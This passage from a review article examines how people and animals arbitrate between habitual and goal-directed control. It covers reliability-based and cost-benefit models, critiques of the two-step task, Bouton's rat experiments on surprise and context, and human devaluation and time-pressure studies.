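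In that version, people tried to avoid electric shocks. They again planned more when the rule made outcomes depend on colour, and the arbitration model described their choices well. They also switched between the systems more readily than the participants in Lee and colleagues' study, who played for money. But those participants were in a brain scanner and the people who received shocks were not, so the difference may not be due to pain.

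Kim and colleagues asked whether a harder planning problem also affects arbitration. Their 24 participants made two choices per trial to win silver, red or blue tokens, whose values changed from trial to trial. The first choice always had two options. Depending on the block, the second had two or four, and the transition probabilities were either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5. Blocks lasted only three to seven trials, and participants had to learn from experience how predictable the transitions were.

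On average, people planned more when they had four options instead of two, although Kim and colleagues had expected the extra options to overload the planner and push people towards habit. They compared 117 versions of the arbitration model, and in the version that best explained the choices, going from two to four options doubled the rate at which control shifted towards planning. Unpredictable transitions had the opposite effect, as the reliability rule requires. When transitions were unpredictable and there were four options, participants returned to model-free control. Kim and colleagues suggest that people plan harder as a task gets harder, until the benefit of planning no longer justifies the effort.

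The best-fitting equation doesn't contain that tipping point. In the worked example, doubling u raises the long-run weight on planning from 0.25 to 0.40 when transitions are predictable, and from 0.14 to 0.25 when they are not. Uncertainty reduces the effect of the extra options but doesn't reverse it. The return to model-free control therefore has to come largely from changes in the reliabilities.

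Kim and colleagues also measured how often people chose as an ideal planner with full knowledge of the task would. This measure doesn't depend on the arbitration model, and it showed a clear interaction between uncertainty and the number of options. However, a person can fall short of an ideal planner by planning badly or by not planning. Having four options also gives the model-free system less experience of each one, so changing the number of options didn't affect planning alone.

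The short blocks limit what the experiment can show about everyday habits. Kim and colleagues chose them to make control shift often enough for a brain scanner to detect, and they expect shifts in everyday life to be slower. Their model also assumes that the planner keeps calculating values even when habit is in control. In the long run that would defeat the purpose of having a habit, so they suspect the planner eventually stops running. If it does, something has to restart it, and a rule that only adjusts weights between two running systems doesn't explain how.

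Reliability also seems to guide choices between other strategies. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, people could learn from their own outcomes or by watching someone else, and they favoured whichever was more reliable. Participants whose choices best fitted an arbitration model based on absolute prediction errors shifted the most between the two.

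### Reliability signals in prefrontal cortex

If the brain arbitrates by reliability, some part of it should track how reliable each system is. Lee and colleagues found that activity in two regions towards the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked both reliabilities and the comparison between them. Kim and colleagues, who scanned 22 of their participants, again found both reliability signals in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. Activity there most closely tracked the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time. The signal was weaker when participants had four options.

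A reliability signal changes more slowly than the prediction errors it summarises, because it is an average over many of them. In Kim and colleagues' scans, state prediction errors themselves corresponded to activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors to activity in the ventral striatum.

The arbitrator may work mainly by suppressing habits. Lee and colleagues found that its connection with regions that encode model-free values changed with the degree of planning, but they found no such change for regions involved in goal-directed learning. In Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, O'Doherty suggests that habit may be the default, which the arbitrator holds back when planning is needed, an idea he says future work could test.

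Stimulating a brain region tests its role more directly than scanning it. In *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, researchers passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, where earlier work had found reliability signals. Excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifted the balance between model-based and model-free learning in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the region affects the balance, but it doesn't show that the region calculates reliability from prediction errors, since changing how easily people can plan might have a similar effect.

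### The cost of planning

Reliability leaves out an obvious reason for relying on habit, which is that planning takes time. Rats at a junction in a maze often pause and look both ways before choosing, and they do this less as training continues. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) proposed that an agent should plan only when better information is worth more than the reward it could collect in the time that planning takes. In Ding's notation, the agent plans when

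VPI > R × τ

VPI is the value of perfect information, the average gain from learning an action's true value before choosing. R is the average reward per unit of time, and τ is the time that planning takes.

Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 0.6. Its stored estimate for an alternative is 0.5, based on a 20 per cent chance that the alternative is worth 0.9 and an 80 per cent chance that it is worth 0.4. Planning would change the agent's choice only in the first case, where it would gain 0.3, so perfect information is worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If planning takes two seconds and the agent normally earns 0.02 per second, it gives up 0.04 by planning, so planning is worth doing. If the agent normally earns 0.05 per second, it gives up 0.10 by planning and should stick with the habit.

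In Keramati and colleagues' model, a disappointing outcome lowers the value the agent assigns to its usual action, which can make the alternative more worth investigating. It also lowers R, so the agent gives up less reward by taking time to plan. An unexpectedly good outcome can have the opposite effects, whereas under Lee and colleagues' rule good and bad surprises affect reliability in the same way. Keramati and colleagues also assume that planning gives almost perfect answers if it has enough time. A state prediction error therefore gives the agent no reason to distrust its planner, and the professor's barrier doesn't push him towards habit.

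The cost-benefit theory also differs from Daw and colleagues' account in a way that experiments could test. Suppose a rat learns two actions, and one produces a much better food than the other. Daw and colleagues' account predicts that both actions stay goal-directed however long training lasts, because control depends on how uncertain each action's value is. The cost-benefit theory predicts that the rat will eventually form a habit, because more information about the worse action is unlikely to change its choice.

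Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013) used a similar comparison in a model that acts on stored values by default and simulates future outcomes only when doing so seems worthwhile. The worth of simulating an action rises with the agent's uncertainty about its value and falls as the gap between the two options grows:

value of information = uncertainty / (|Q₁ − Q₂| + ε)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the two options, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In simulated mazes with a single stable reward, the agent planned less and less as it learned. When the reward suddenly moved, the agent's uncertainty rose and it began to plan again. This is close to the original proposal that an error ends a habit, but it is a prediction from a simulation that Ding notes still needs testing in experiments.

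### The two-step task

Much of the evidence on the demands of planning comes from variants of the two-step task, which *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* introduced in 2011. A person first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second-stage situation 70 per cent of the time, and to the other option's situation otherwise. The person then makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

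Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free learning from planning. Suppose a participant picks option A, which usually leads to the pink screen, but lands on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A led to a reward. A planner becomes more likely to pick B, because B leads to the blue screen more often. People in the original study did some of both. Their choices depended on whether the last trial was rewarded and on whether the reward had followed a common or a rare transition. *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* reports the same mixture.

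Planning earns little or no extra money in the original task. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, used both this task and a variant in which planning did earn more. According to Ding, people planned more in the variant when a trial's stakes were higher, but higher stakes made no difference in the original task. People therefore seem to respond to how much planning can earn them, not just to the amount at stake.

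*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn from experience alone how useful planning is. On each trial, 140 students saw one of two pairs of spaceships and chose a ship. In both pairs, one ship always went to a red planet and the other to a purple one. An alien on the planet they reached then gave them points. After a good reward on the red planet, a planner will choose the red-planet ship from either pair, but a model-free learner only becomes more likely to choose the ship it used.

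For the first 125 trials, the pair usually repeated from one trial to the next for one group and usually alternated for the other. Planning is more useful when the pairs alternate, because the agent needs to apply what it learned from one pair to the other. Both groups then did another 125 trials with equal numbers of repetitions and alternations. The group that had seen more alternations planned more in this second phase, by 0.4 standard deviations (one-sided test). Both groups were now doing the same task, so the difference must have carried over from the first phase. This is a moderate effect in a single experiment, and it shows gradual adjustment to a whole environment rather than a response to one unexpected event.

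All of these conclusions depend on the two-step task measuring what it is supposed to measure. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that it can misclassify planners, because a person who plans with a mistaken idea of how the task works can produce the same mixture of choices as someone who combines planning with model-free learning. They found signs that many participants did misunderstand the task. When participants received more detailed instructions, their choices became mostly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning.

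*Disrupted state transition learning as a computational marker of compulsivity* shows how this can happen by simulating planners that changed their beliefs about transitions too quickly. These planners reproduced the pattern of choices that the original study had taken as evidence of weaker planning. Suppose a planner believes that A leads to the blue screen 30 per cent of the time and B leads there 70 per cent of the time. It picks A, lands on the blue screen and wins. With a learning rate of 0.8 for transitions, it raises its estimate of A's chance of leading to blue to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86, so it picks A again. If it hadn't won, it would now avoid A. Its choices look like those of a model-free learner even though it is planning with an unstable model.

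Ding replies with brain scans from many people doing the two-step task. The scans showed both model-free and model-based learning signals in the striatum, which Ding takes as evidence that model-free learning does occur in the task. The scans make it harder to argue that people only plan, but they don't show which strategy produced a given choice. The original study also found that signals in the ventral striatum fitted reward prediction errors better when the errors included some model-based predictions, so activity there doesn't cleanly separate the two systems.

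Better task designs can answer part of the objection. Held and colleagues used fixed transitions and trained participants on them thoroughly, which makes mistaken or unstable beliefs about where each choice leads much less likely. But even a perfect measure of model-free learning in this task would not measure habit, because it would capture participants repeating choices that were recently rewarded, whereas an overtrained rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

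## Do surprising outcomes return habits to goal-directed control in rats?

Rats are well suited to testing whether a prediction error can end a habit. An experimenter can train a rat until it keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, surprise it, and then use devaluation to test whether its pressing depends on the food's value again. Bouton and colleagues did this in 2020 with unexpected food, and the rats' pressing became goal-directed. It is less clear whether prediction error caused the change.

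### A different pellet and an unexpected meal

In the first experiment, rats had extended training to press a lever, some for grain pellets and others for sucrose pellets. In one final session, half of the rats earned the other kind of pellet, while the rest earned their usual kind. The researchers then gave some rats in each group an aversion to their original pellet and measured how much all the rats pressed when pressing earned no food. The aversion did not reduce pressing in rats that had earned their usual pellet in the final session, so their pressing was a habit. It did reduce pressing in rats that had earned the other pellet.

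The aversion was to the original pellet, although pressing the lever had most recently produced a different one. Rats that had experienced the swap must therefore still have connected the lever with the original pellet. The swap came before the aversion training, so its effect lasted beyond the session in which it happened.

A second experiment devalued the food differently, by letting rats eat their fill of it before the test. Bouton and colleagues had difficulty finding evidence of habit this way, even after extensive training, possibly because the meal itself had changed how the rats controlled their behaviour.

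The third experiment tested this possibility. The researchers again trained a habit and gave rats an aversion to the pellet they had earned. Immediately before the test, some rats spent 30 minutes in their home cages eating a different pellet, unrelated to the lever. The aversion reduced pressing only in rats that had eaten this meal. Rats without an aversion ate the same meal, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the reduction.

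If a meal can turn a habit back into a goal-directed action, tests that devalue food by feeding it to animals may miss some habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, for example, every mouse ate one flavour or another before each test. But a meal doesn't always have this effect, because the rats that Drummond and Niv describe kept pressing a lever when they were no longer hungry.

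### Free food in another box

Bouton's laboratory found a similar effect by accident. In an experiment on brain regions, Shipman and colleagues trained rats extensively on one response in one box. Towards the end of training, they mixed in sessions in a different box, where a new response earned food. Devaluation reduced both responses, even though the rats had practised the original one enough for it to become a habit.

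Trask, Shipman and colleagues (2020), in *Some factors that restore goal-direction to a habitual behavior*, ran four experiments to find out what makes a rat's habit goal-directed again. Rewarding a new response in a second box had this effect, even when the new response earned a different kind of pellet, but just spending time in that box did not. The rats didn't need to learn a new response, because free pellets in the second box were enough. However, the sessions in the second box had to alternate with the last sessions of the original training. When they began after that training had finished, the original response stayed a habit.

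The original lever still produced the usual pellets on the usual schedule, so free food in another box caused no error in the predictions behind the habit. The rat therefore had no new reason to revise the value of pressing the lever. If surprise restored goal-directed control, it must have had a more general effect on the rat.

The importance of timing is harder to explain by surprise alone, because food in a new box should be just as unexpected after the original training as during it. The effect of surprise may wear off unless the rat soon presses the lever again. Rats did so during the test in the pre-feeding experiment, and during the remaining training sessions in Trask and colleagues' experiments. But this explanation combines results from different procedures, and surprise from the pellet swap still had an effect after aversion training.

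### How surprise might restore attention

Bouton explains these results with a theory of attention that Pearce and Hall published in 1980. It concerns Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, whatever the animal does. In the theory's simplest form, the attention that a cue receives on the next trial depends on the size of the last prediction error:

attention = |reward received − reward predicted|

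Suppose a pellet has a value of 1. If every tone brings a pellet, the rat's prediction rises to 1, and the error and attention both fall to 0. If a random half of the tones bring one, the prediction settles at about 0.5. Each tone produces an error of about 0.5, whether or not the pellet arrives, and the rat keeps paying attention. Experiments support this pattern. Rats keep orienting towards a light that is followed by food half the time, but lose interest in one that always is. A surprising outcome can restore their attention.

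Bouton extends the idea from cues to behaviour. As food becomes predictable, the rat pays less attention to what it is doing, and pressing becomes a habit. Surprising food may restore that attention, so that the rat once again remembers the outcome when it presses. On this view the rat needs no evidence that the lever has stopped working, which would explain why free food somewhere else can change how it presses.

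### Food after every cue or half of them

If predictable food produces habits, uncertain food should prevent them. *Stimulus control of actions and habits* (Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence for this. Rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone still had no habit after 66 sessions. They pressed about 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute outside it. With 8-minute tones, pressing did become a habit.

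The long tones always included a pellet, but about half of the short ones ended before the rat could earn one. The researchers therefore kept the tone at 30 seconds and changed how reliably it led to food. Pressing became a habit when rats could earn a pellet during every tone, but stayed goal-directed when they could earn one during only half of the tones. The total number of rewarded presses was the same, so practice alone did not explain the difference.

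Bouton describes two later experiments with 6-second tones and much more frequent rewards. In both, every tone brought food for one group of rats, and half the tones did for the other. In one experiment, rewarded tones came equally often for both groups, and the half-rewarded group also heard unrewarded tones in between. In the other, both groups heard tones equally often overall. The combined results again showed habits when every tone brought food and goal-directed pressing when half did.

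This pattern disappeared when the cue was the insertion of the lever. In a procedure that Vandaele and colleagues developed, a lever slides into the box, the fifth press earns food, and the lever slides out again. When Bouton's laboratory used lever insertion as the cue, habits formed whether every insertion led to food or only half did. Bouton suggests that a moving lever is so noticeable that unrewarded trials do little to weaken its link with food. The rats pressed at similar rates in both conditions, which fits this idea, but he acknowledges that he has no complete explanation.

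The theory also needs a definition of a trial. In the standard procedure, the lever is available for the whole session and most presses earn nothing, yet habits form readily. In Bouton's account, the cue can be the box, since every session in it includes food. But then whether food is predictable depends on the time span considered, and Pearce and Hall's rule doesn't specify which span matters to a rat.

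Mackintosh's 1975 theory of attention explains the experiments with tones differently. In this theory, an animal attends to the best predictor of food and ignores weaker ones. A tone that always leads to food could therefore draw attention away from pressing, while an unreliable tone would leave more attention on pressing. The theory can also explain why habits form more readily when food depends on the passage of time than when it depends on the number of presses. When food depends on the number of presses, pressing faster earns food faster, so pressing is a good predictor and keeps the animal's attention. Pearce and Hall's rule wrongly implies that attention to such a reliable response should fall, but it gives a more direct reason for attention to return after a surprise.

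The experiments measured lever pressing, not attention, so they cannot show which theory is right. Bouton also doubts that existing reinforcement-learning models can explain why cues rewarded only half the time prevent habits. Lee and colleagues' reliability rule, for example, makes no firm prediction, because unpredictable food can produce both reward prediction errors, which favour planning, and state prediction errors, which favour habit.

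### A change of context

Moving a rat to a different box can also restore goal-directed control. In experiments that Bouton reviews, Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a little training in one box, where pressing was goal-directed, and then much more in a box that looked, smelled and felt different, until pressing there was a habit. After the rats had acquired an aversion to the pellets in both boxes, their pressing was still a habit in the second box but goal-directed in the first. In another experiment, pressing was also goal-directed in a box where the rats had never earned food.

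These results support Bouton's view that habit learning suppresses knowledge of an action's outcome without erasing it. The rats must have kept that knowledge while they were pressing out of habit, because the aversion later made them press less. This conflicts with Perez and Dickinson's assumption in *A theory of actions and habits* that habit learning erases the knowledge.

Bouton compares habit learning to extinction. A response that has faded because it no longer earns food often returns when the animal moves to a different place, so extinction does not erase the original learning. Bouton proposes that habit learning likewise suppresses goal-directed control mainly in the context where the habit formed, and that goal-directed control can return in other contexts because the suppression is weaker there.

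A change of context could return a habit to goal-directed control without a prediction error. Thrailkill and Bouton studied how such a change affects actions and habits, and Bouton reports that habits weaken outside the training box. If the box is part of what triggers a habit, moving the rat removes some of the trigger, and goal-directed control can then return.

Steinfeld and Bouton also found that a long run of missing rewards can leave a habit intact. They trained a habit in one box, then let the rats press without food in another until they had almost stopped. When the rats returned to the original box, they began pressing again, still out of habit. In Trask and colleagues' experiments, free pellets in another box turned a habit back into a goal-directed action, so unexpected food may be more effective than missing food. But the missing rewards came after the original training, and unexpected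 food also failed to change the habit when it came after training.

A change of context can also impair goal-directed control. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats learned to associate one place with junk food and another with ordinary chow, then learned to press levers in a third. Their choices were goal-directed in the training place and the chow place, but not in the junk-food place. A cue that the rats associated with chow restored goal-directed choice in the junk-food place. The rats did not start with an established habit, so this doesn't directly contradict Steinfeld and Bouton's results. But it shows that what an animal has learned about a place can matter more than whether the place differs from the training box.

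### Was surprise the cause?

The pellet swap is evidence against one simple version of the prediction-error explanation, in which a habit ends because its outcome is worse than expected. Suppose a rat values sucrose at 1.2 and grain at 1. Switching from grain to sucrose produces a reward prediction error of +0.2, and switching from sucrose to grain produces an error of −0.2. If only negative errors restored goal-directed control, only the rats switched to grain should have regained it. However, Bouton reports the combined result for both directions, so this comparison is not decisive.

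Lee and colleagues' rule ignores the sign of a reward prediction error, so it would treat both swaps alike. But if a rat values the two foods equally, the swap can produce only a state prediction error, which under this rule shifts control toward habit. The rule can therefore explain the result only if the rats valued the foods differently enough to produce substantial reward prediction errors.

A rat can be surprised by sucrose only if it expects grain, yet a rat pressing out of habit is supposedly not thinking of the outcome. The expectation could come from the box instead of the lever. Bouton points out that Pavlovian responses remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, so an animal can still associate a place with a particular food after its pressing has become a habit.

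A change of context, rather than surprise, could plausibly explain the return to goal-directed control, and Bouton suggests that unexpected food may work as a context change. He includes hunger, stress, drug states and the passage of time among the possible parts of a context. Pre-feeding changes at least one of these, since it leaves the rat less hungry than it was during training. Lower hunger could also favour planning in the theory of Keramati and colleagues, because food is worth less to a full rat, so it gives up less by taking time to plan.

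An experiment could separate surprise from hunger by making the meal predictable. Rats could learn that a light in their home cage signals 30 minutes of irrelevant pellets, at times when no lever training follows. The experimenter could then turn on the light and provide the meal before the test, so the rats would expect the food but be less hungry than usual. If their pressing remained a habit, surprise would better explain the original result. If it became goal-directed, a change in hunger or context would be enough.

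Independent replication would be especially useful because the pellet swap, the pre-feeding experiment and the experiments with free food in another box all come from Bouton's laboratory. Bouton suggests that unnoticed features of a procedure might explain some failures to find habits in people. That is possible, but this explanation makes the theory hard to test unless researchers specify in advance which events should restore goal-directed control and check whether they occurred.

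### An abrupt switch in mice

Devaluation tests at a few points in training can show that control has changed, but not exactly when. Moore, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior*, tracked the change from trial to trial in mice. The mice always had slightly acidic water in their cages and could earn plain water by responding to a particular sound. They didn't much like the acidic water, so they had a reason to work for plain water without being very thirsty.

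At first, the mice alternated between periods of responding to the sound and periods of ignoring it, which the researchers interpreted as goal-directed behaviour. After thousands of trials, these fluctuations suddenly stopped and the mice responded every time. Their movements became more automatic, devaluation no longer affected their responses, and their pupils reacted less to errors. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum on both sides of the brain prevented the switch. According to Johns Hopkins University's *Habits form far faster than science previously thought, new research shows*, the researchers had not changed the task when the switch occurred.

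Moore and colleagues suggest that a higher-level process arbitrates between goal-directed and habitual control. The abrupt change fits this idea but doesn't show what the process measures. In Daw and colleagues' theory, for example, slow changes in the controllers' uncertainty can cause a sudden switch in control. A gradual decline in attention could do the same if control switched at a threshold.

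The weaker pupil responses fit Bouton's suggestion that animals pay less attention to habitual behaviour. They also complicate the idea that errors end habits, because an animal may become less responsive to errors just when it needs them to break its routine. But errors in this task presumably include responses to the wrong sound, and a mouse that reacts weakly to those might still react strongly to an unfamiliar food. The pupil measurements also don't show whether reduced sensitivity to errors causes habits or results from them.

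Some mice returned to goal-directed behaviour after long habitual periods. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University don't attribute these returns to a surprising event. Outcomes and pupil responses in the trials just before each return could show whether a prediction error came first, or whether habits can also end without one.

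## Has the effect been shown in people?

Bouton's experiments trained rats until they had formed a habit, then surprised them. The same experiment is harder to run on people, because researchers have struggled to instill habits strong enough that people keep working for something they no longer want. If no habit has formed, people who respond to an outcome's value after a surprise may have been goal-directed all along.

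### Five attempts to train a habit

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one until they had had enough. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days of training they kept pressing for it. For years this was the only experiment to show that extra training gives people habits.

Five later attempts to produce such an effect all failed, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). The last two closely copied the snack experiment. The final column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the results fit a model in which extra training does not change the effect of devaluation than one in which it does. A value above 1 favours no change.

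| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.8 |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.7 |
| Press keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.0 |
| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

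The noise experiment gives a slight hint of an effect, but people who had 96 trials per cue were no more habitual than those who had four. Participants generally adjusted well. When the experimenter disconnected the electrode on one wrist, responses to the cue for that shock fell by 74 percentage points, while responses to the other cue fell by two.

Bayes factors of about 4 are only moderate evidence, so the training may have had a small effect that these experiments missed. The training may also have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit. In the two snack experiments, the researchers also reminded participants each day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more food, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day.

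In Bouton's view, an unnoticed feature of the experiments may switch people's habits back to goal-directed control. An obvious candidate in the snack experiments is the bonus bowl of one snack that participants could eat freely just before the test, much like the unexpected meal that restored goal-directed control in his rats. But Tricomi's participants got the same bonus, and those with more training kept pressing.

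The other three experiments involved no meal, though a disconnected electrode or news of a "stock market crash" that made some coins worthless might also surprise people. But if every devaluation counts as a surprise, Bouton's theory could explain almost any failure to find habits in people.

### People who still want the reward

Two more teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, repeated the snack experiment and again found no effect of extra training. Gera's team ran it inside a brain scanner, as Tricomi had, so the scanner's noise and stress are unlikely to explain the original result. Both teams noticed that most participants hardly changed their pressing after devaluation, however long they had trained. They concluded that one day was enough to form a habit, so further training could add little.

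*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the food. A participant who is full of crisps knows that nobody will make them eat the crisps they earn, so they might collect some for later, or press because they are bored. The experimenter would count this as a habit even though it serves a goal.

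To test the idea, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that earned money. After one or three days of training, they told 107 participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Extra training again had no significant effect on how far people adjusted (partial η² = 0.02, or about 2 per cent of the relevant variation). About two-thirds of participants sharply cut their pressing for the costly item, and most of the others cut it somewhat. Of the people trained for one day, 56 per cent cut it sharply, compared with 77 per cent of those trained for three. If training produced habits, that share should have been lower after three days than after one.

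People who pressed more for the costly item also tended to rate it as less unpleasant. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much people adjusted was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two snack studies and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Weak devaluation therefore probably explains some of the apparent habits, but these correlations leave most of the variation between people unexplained.

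Changing from snacks to money could also have affected more than the strength of the devaluation. A clear warning about losing money may make people think before they press, which could hide an existing habit.

Tasks that measure model-free learning don't solve the problem. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which model-free learning, measured by the two-step task, was unrelated to how people responded to devaluation.

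### Too little time to think

If people can overrule a habit when they have time to think, the habit should appear when they are rushed. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019) by controlling how long people had to prepare each response. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials, according to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols, and everyone learned the new arrangement before the test.

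On each test trial, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a different time on each trial, sometimes well before the fourth tone and sometimes just before it. When people had little time to prepare, those with four days of practice pressed the old key more often than those with little practice. When people had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

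These results suggest that practice makes the old response available quickly, and that a slower, goal-directed response replaces it if there is time. The replacement doesn't seem to require a prediction error, since participants already knew the new arrangement and no outcome arrived between the symbol and the key press. People can apparently override a habit within a fraction of a second because they know it is wrong.

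Pressing the old key after a swap differs slightly from working for an unwanted outcome, and *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. Participants learned over six days and 1,440 trials whether to phone or cycle to each of four organisations. In the test, 28 people had to switch responses for two organisations, while another 29 had to stop responding to two organisations whose outcome was no longer wanted. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

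Short preparation times increased habitual responses when people had to switch to the other response, but not when they had to stop responding, possibly because someone who hasn't prepared a response by the deadline does nothing, which is correct after devaluation. Everyone in this study had the same amount of training, so the results can't be used to tell whether more practice would have changed either outcome.

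Slips are also rare after brief training, even with a time limit. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, gave 23 people 144 training trials with pictures of fruit, then told them that some fruits would now lose them points. Participants had 1.5 seconds to respond or hold back. Half of them made five or fewer slips in 72 trials with a devalued fruit. Slips were slower than responses for fruits that still earned points. This fits poorly with the idea that slips happen because a fast habit produces a response before deliberate control can stop it, though conflict between responding and holding back could have slowed the slips.

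### The cost of switching

Errors are a crude measure of habit, because a person can struggle against a habit and still respond correctly. Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, therefore measured how much a habit slows people down when they have to do something else. Participants chose which of two aliens to feed with each of four cookies. The right alien earned them gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the wrong one earned a coin worth five. Two of the cookies appeared much more often than the others during three days of training. The researchers then made gold or diamonds worthless, so the best choice for some cookies was now the alien that gave a coin. Participants had 600 milliseconds to choose.

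Among the 28 people included in the analysis, switching slowed responses to the heavily practised cookies more than responses to the others. The reported statistics imply a large effect (partial η² of roughly 0.44). Accuracy also fell more for the heavily practised cookies.

However, this measure compares each response with its own speed during training. Suppose someone responds to a heavily practised cookie in 350 milliseconds and a less practised one in 400, and takes 450 to give the new response to either. The switching cost is 100 milliseconds for the first and 50 for the second, although the person switches equally fast on both. Michiels and colleagues argue that losing the advantage of practice is enough to show a habit. Animal researchers usually have a stricter requirement, that animals with extra training adjust less well than animals with less training. Rafei and colleagues also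 point to a study that measured switching costs and old-key errors in the same people and found no correlation between them.

Brain scans from the training phase offer tentative support for the habit interpretation. People with more activity in the left posterior putamen, a part of the striatum that earlier studies had linked to habits, later had higher switching costs for the heavily practised cookies (r = 0.48). But the researchers examined more than 25 regions, and the correlation was not significant once they corrected for this.

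In a second experiment with 25 people, researchers used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in the left premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Accuracy improved during both training and devaluation, whether or not people had practised heavily with a cookie. The pulses may have weakened habits, but an improvement this general could also come from better attention.

### Breaking older habits

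Another approach is to use associations people already have instead of training new ones. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, used the associations of green with going and red with stopping. Students pressed a key when they saw one colour of traffic light and held back for the other. They were better at holding back for red than for green. With unfamiliar blue and purple lights, it made little difference which colour meant stop. The interaction between familiarity and colour had a partial η² of 0.16 among 50 students.

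The researchers then tried to break the habit in two further experiments, each with 100 students. Half the students in each experiment saw red and green lights, starting with green for go and red for stop. Before the colours swapped roles, some of them saw a percentage score for their performance so far. The score did not significantly reduce the rise in failures to hold back after the swap, but it did help students press for red.

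In the other experiment, the experimenter showed students their score and then returned with an unannounced $5 note, supposedly for doing well, though everyone in this group got the money. After the swap, their ability to hold back fell much less than that of students who received neither a score nor money (interaction partial η² = 0.15).

A score combined with an unexpected payment and praise for earning it therefore disrupted the habit. The payment would have produced a positive reward prediction error, so surprise may have restored goal-directed control, but the result fits equally well with students trying harder out of gratitude. The experiment had no group that knew about the $5 from the start, which would have helped to separate these explanations, and no group that received the money without the score.

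The same experiments suggest that ordinary error messages are not enough. Students saw the word "correct" or "incorrect" after every response or failure to respond, so those who pressed for green after the swap saw their mistake at once. Students without the extra feedback still did worse over the whole phase than before the swap. They may have improved during the phase, but the averages wouldn't show it.

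De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment on a more familiar habit, eating popcorn at the cinema. In a cinema, people who reported a strong habit of doing this ate more popcorn even when it was stale. Stale popcorn is a devalued outcome, and the habitual eaters presumably noticed the taste at the first mouthful but kept eating. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no such difference, so the change of place weakened the habit's influence, as a change of box did in Bouton's rats.

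### A strike on the London Underground

In February 2014, a strike closed some London Underground stations for two days and forced many commuters to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) used travel-card records to compare commuters affected by the strike with those whose usual route stayed open. About one in twenty of the affected commuters kept their new route after the strike ended.

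The strike is good evidence that an interruption can change an everyday routine for the long term, because it affected some commuters and not others for reasons that had little to do with their habits. It is much weaker evidence about prediction errors. Like the barrier in the professor's path, a closed station forces people to take a detour whether or not their brains produce an error signal. The unions had also announced the strike beforehand, so many people would have planned a detour before leaving home.

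The lasting changes also seem to depend on what commuters learned. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that some people had been taking a slow route because they relied on the map. Anyone who found a faster route during the strike had a good reason to keep it. An error signal might have prompted them to look for that route earlier, while the old one was still open, but the strike forced them to look. Most affected commuters did not keep a new route, so the interruption alone was usually not enough to change the routine permanently.

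### Surprise followed by devaluation

On this evidence, the effect Bouton's laboratory found in rats has not been shown in people. None of these human studies trained a habit, surprised people and then tested whether their behaviour once again depended on the outcome's value. The $5 experiment comes closest, but it changed which response was correct instead of making an outcome unwanted, and it mixed surprise with a reward for good work.

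The task with cookies and aliens could provide a more direct test, because it combines devaluation with a measure that does change with training. Just before the devaluation, cookies that had always earned gold could start earning diamonds, and vice versa. Some participants would get no warning of this swap, while others would hear about it first. The experimenter would then need to tell everyone that the original pairings were back, so that they knew which cookies the devaluation affected. If surprise restores goal-directed control, the unexpected swap should reduce the extra difficulty of switching away from heavily practised responses more than the announced one does.

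## Which brain signals could interrupt a routine action?

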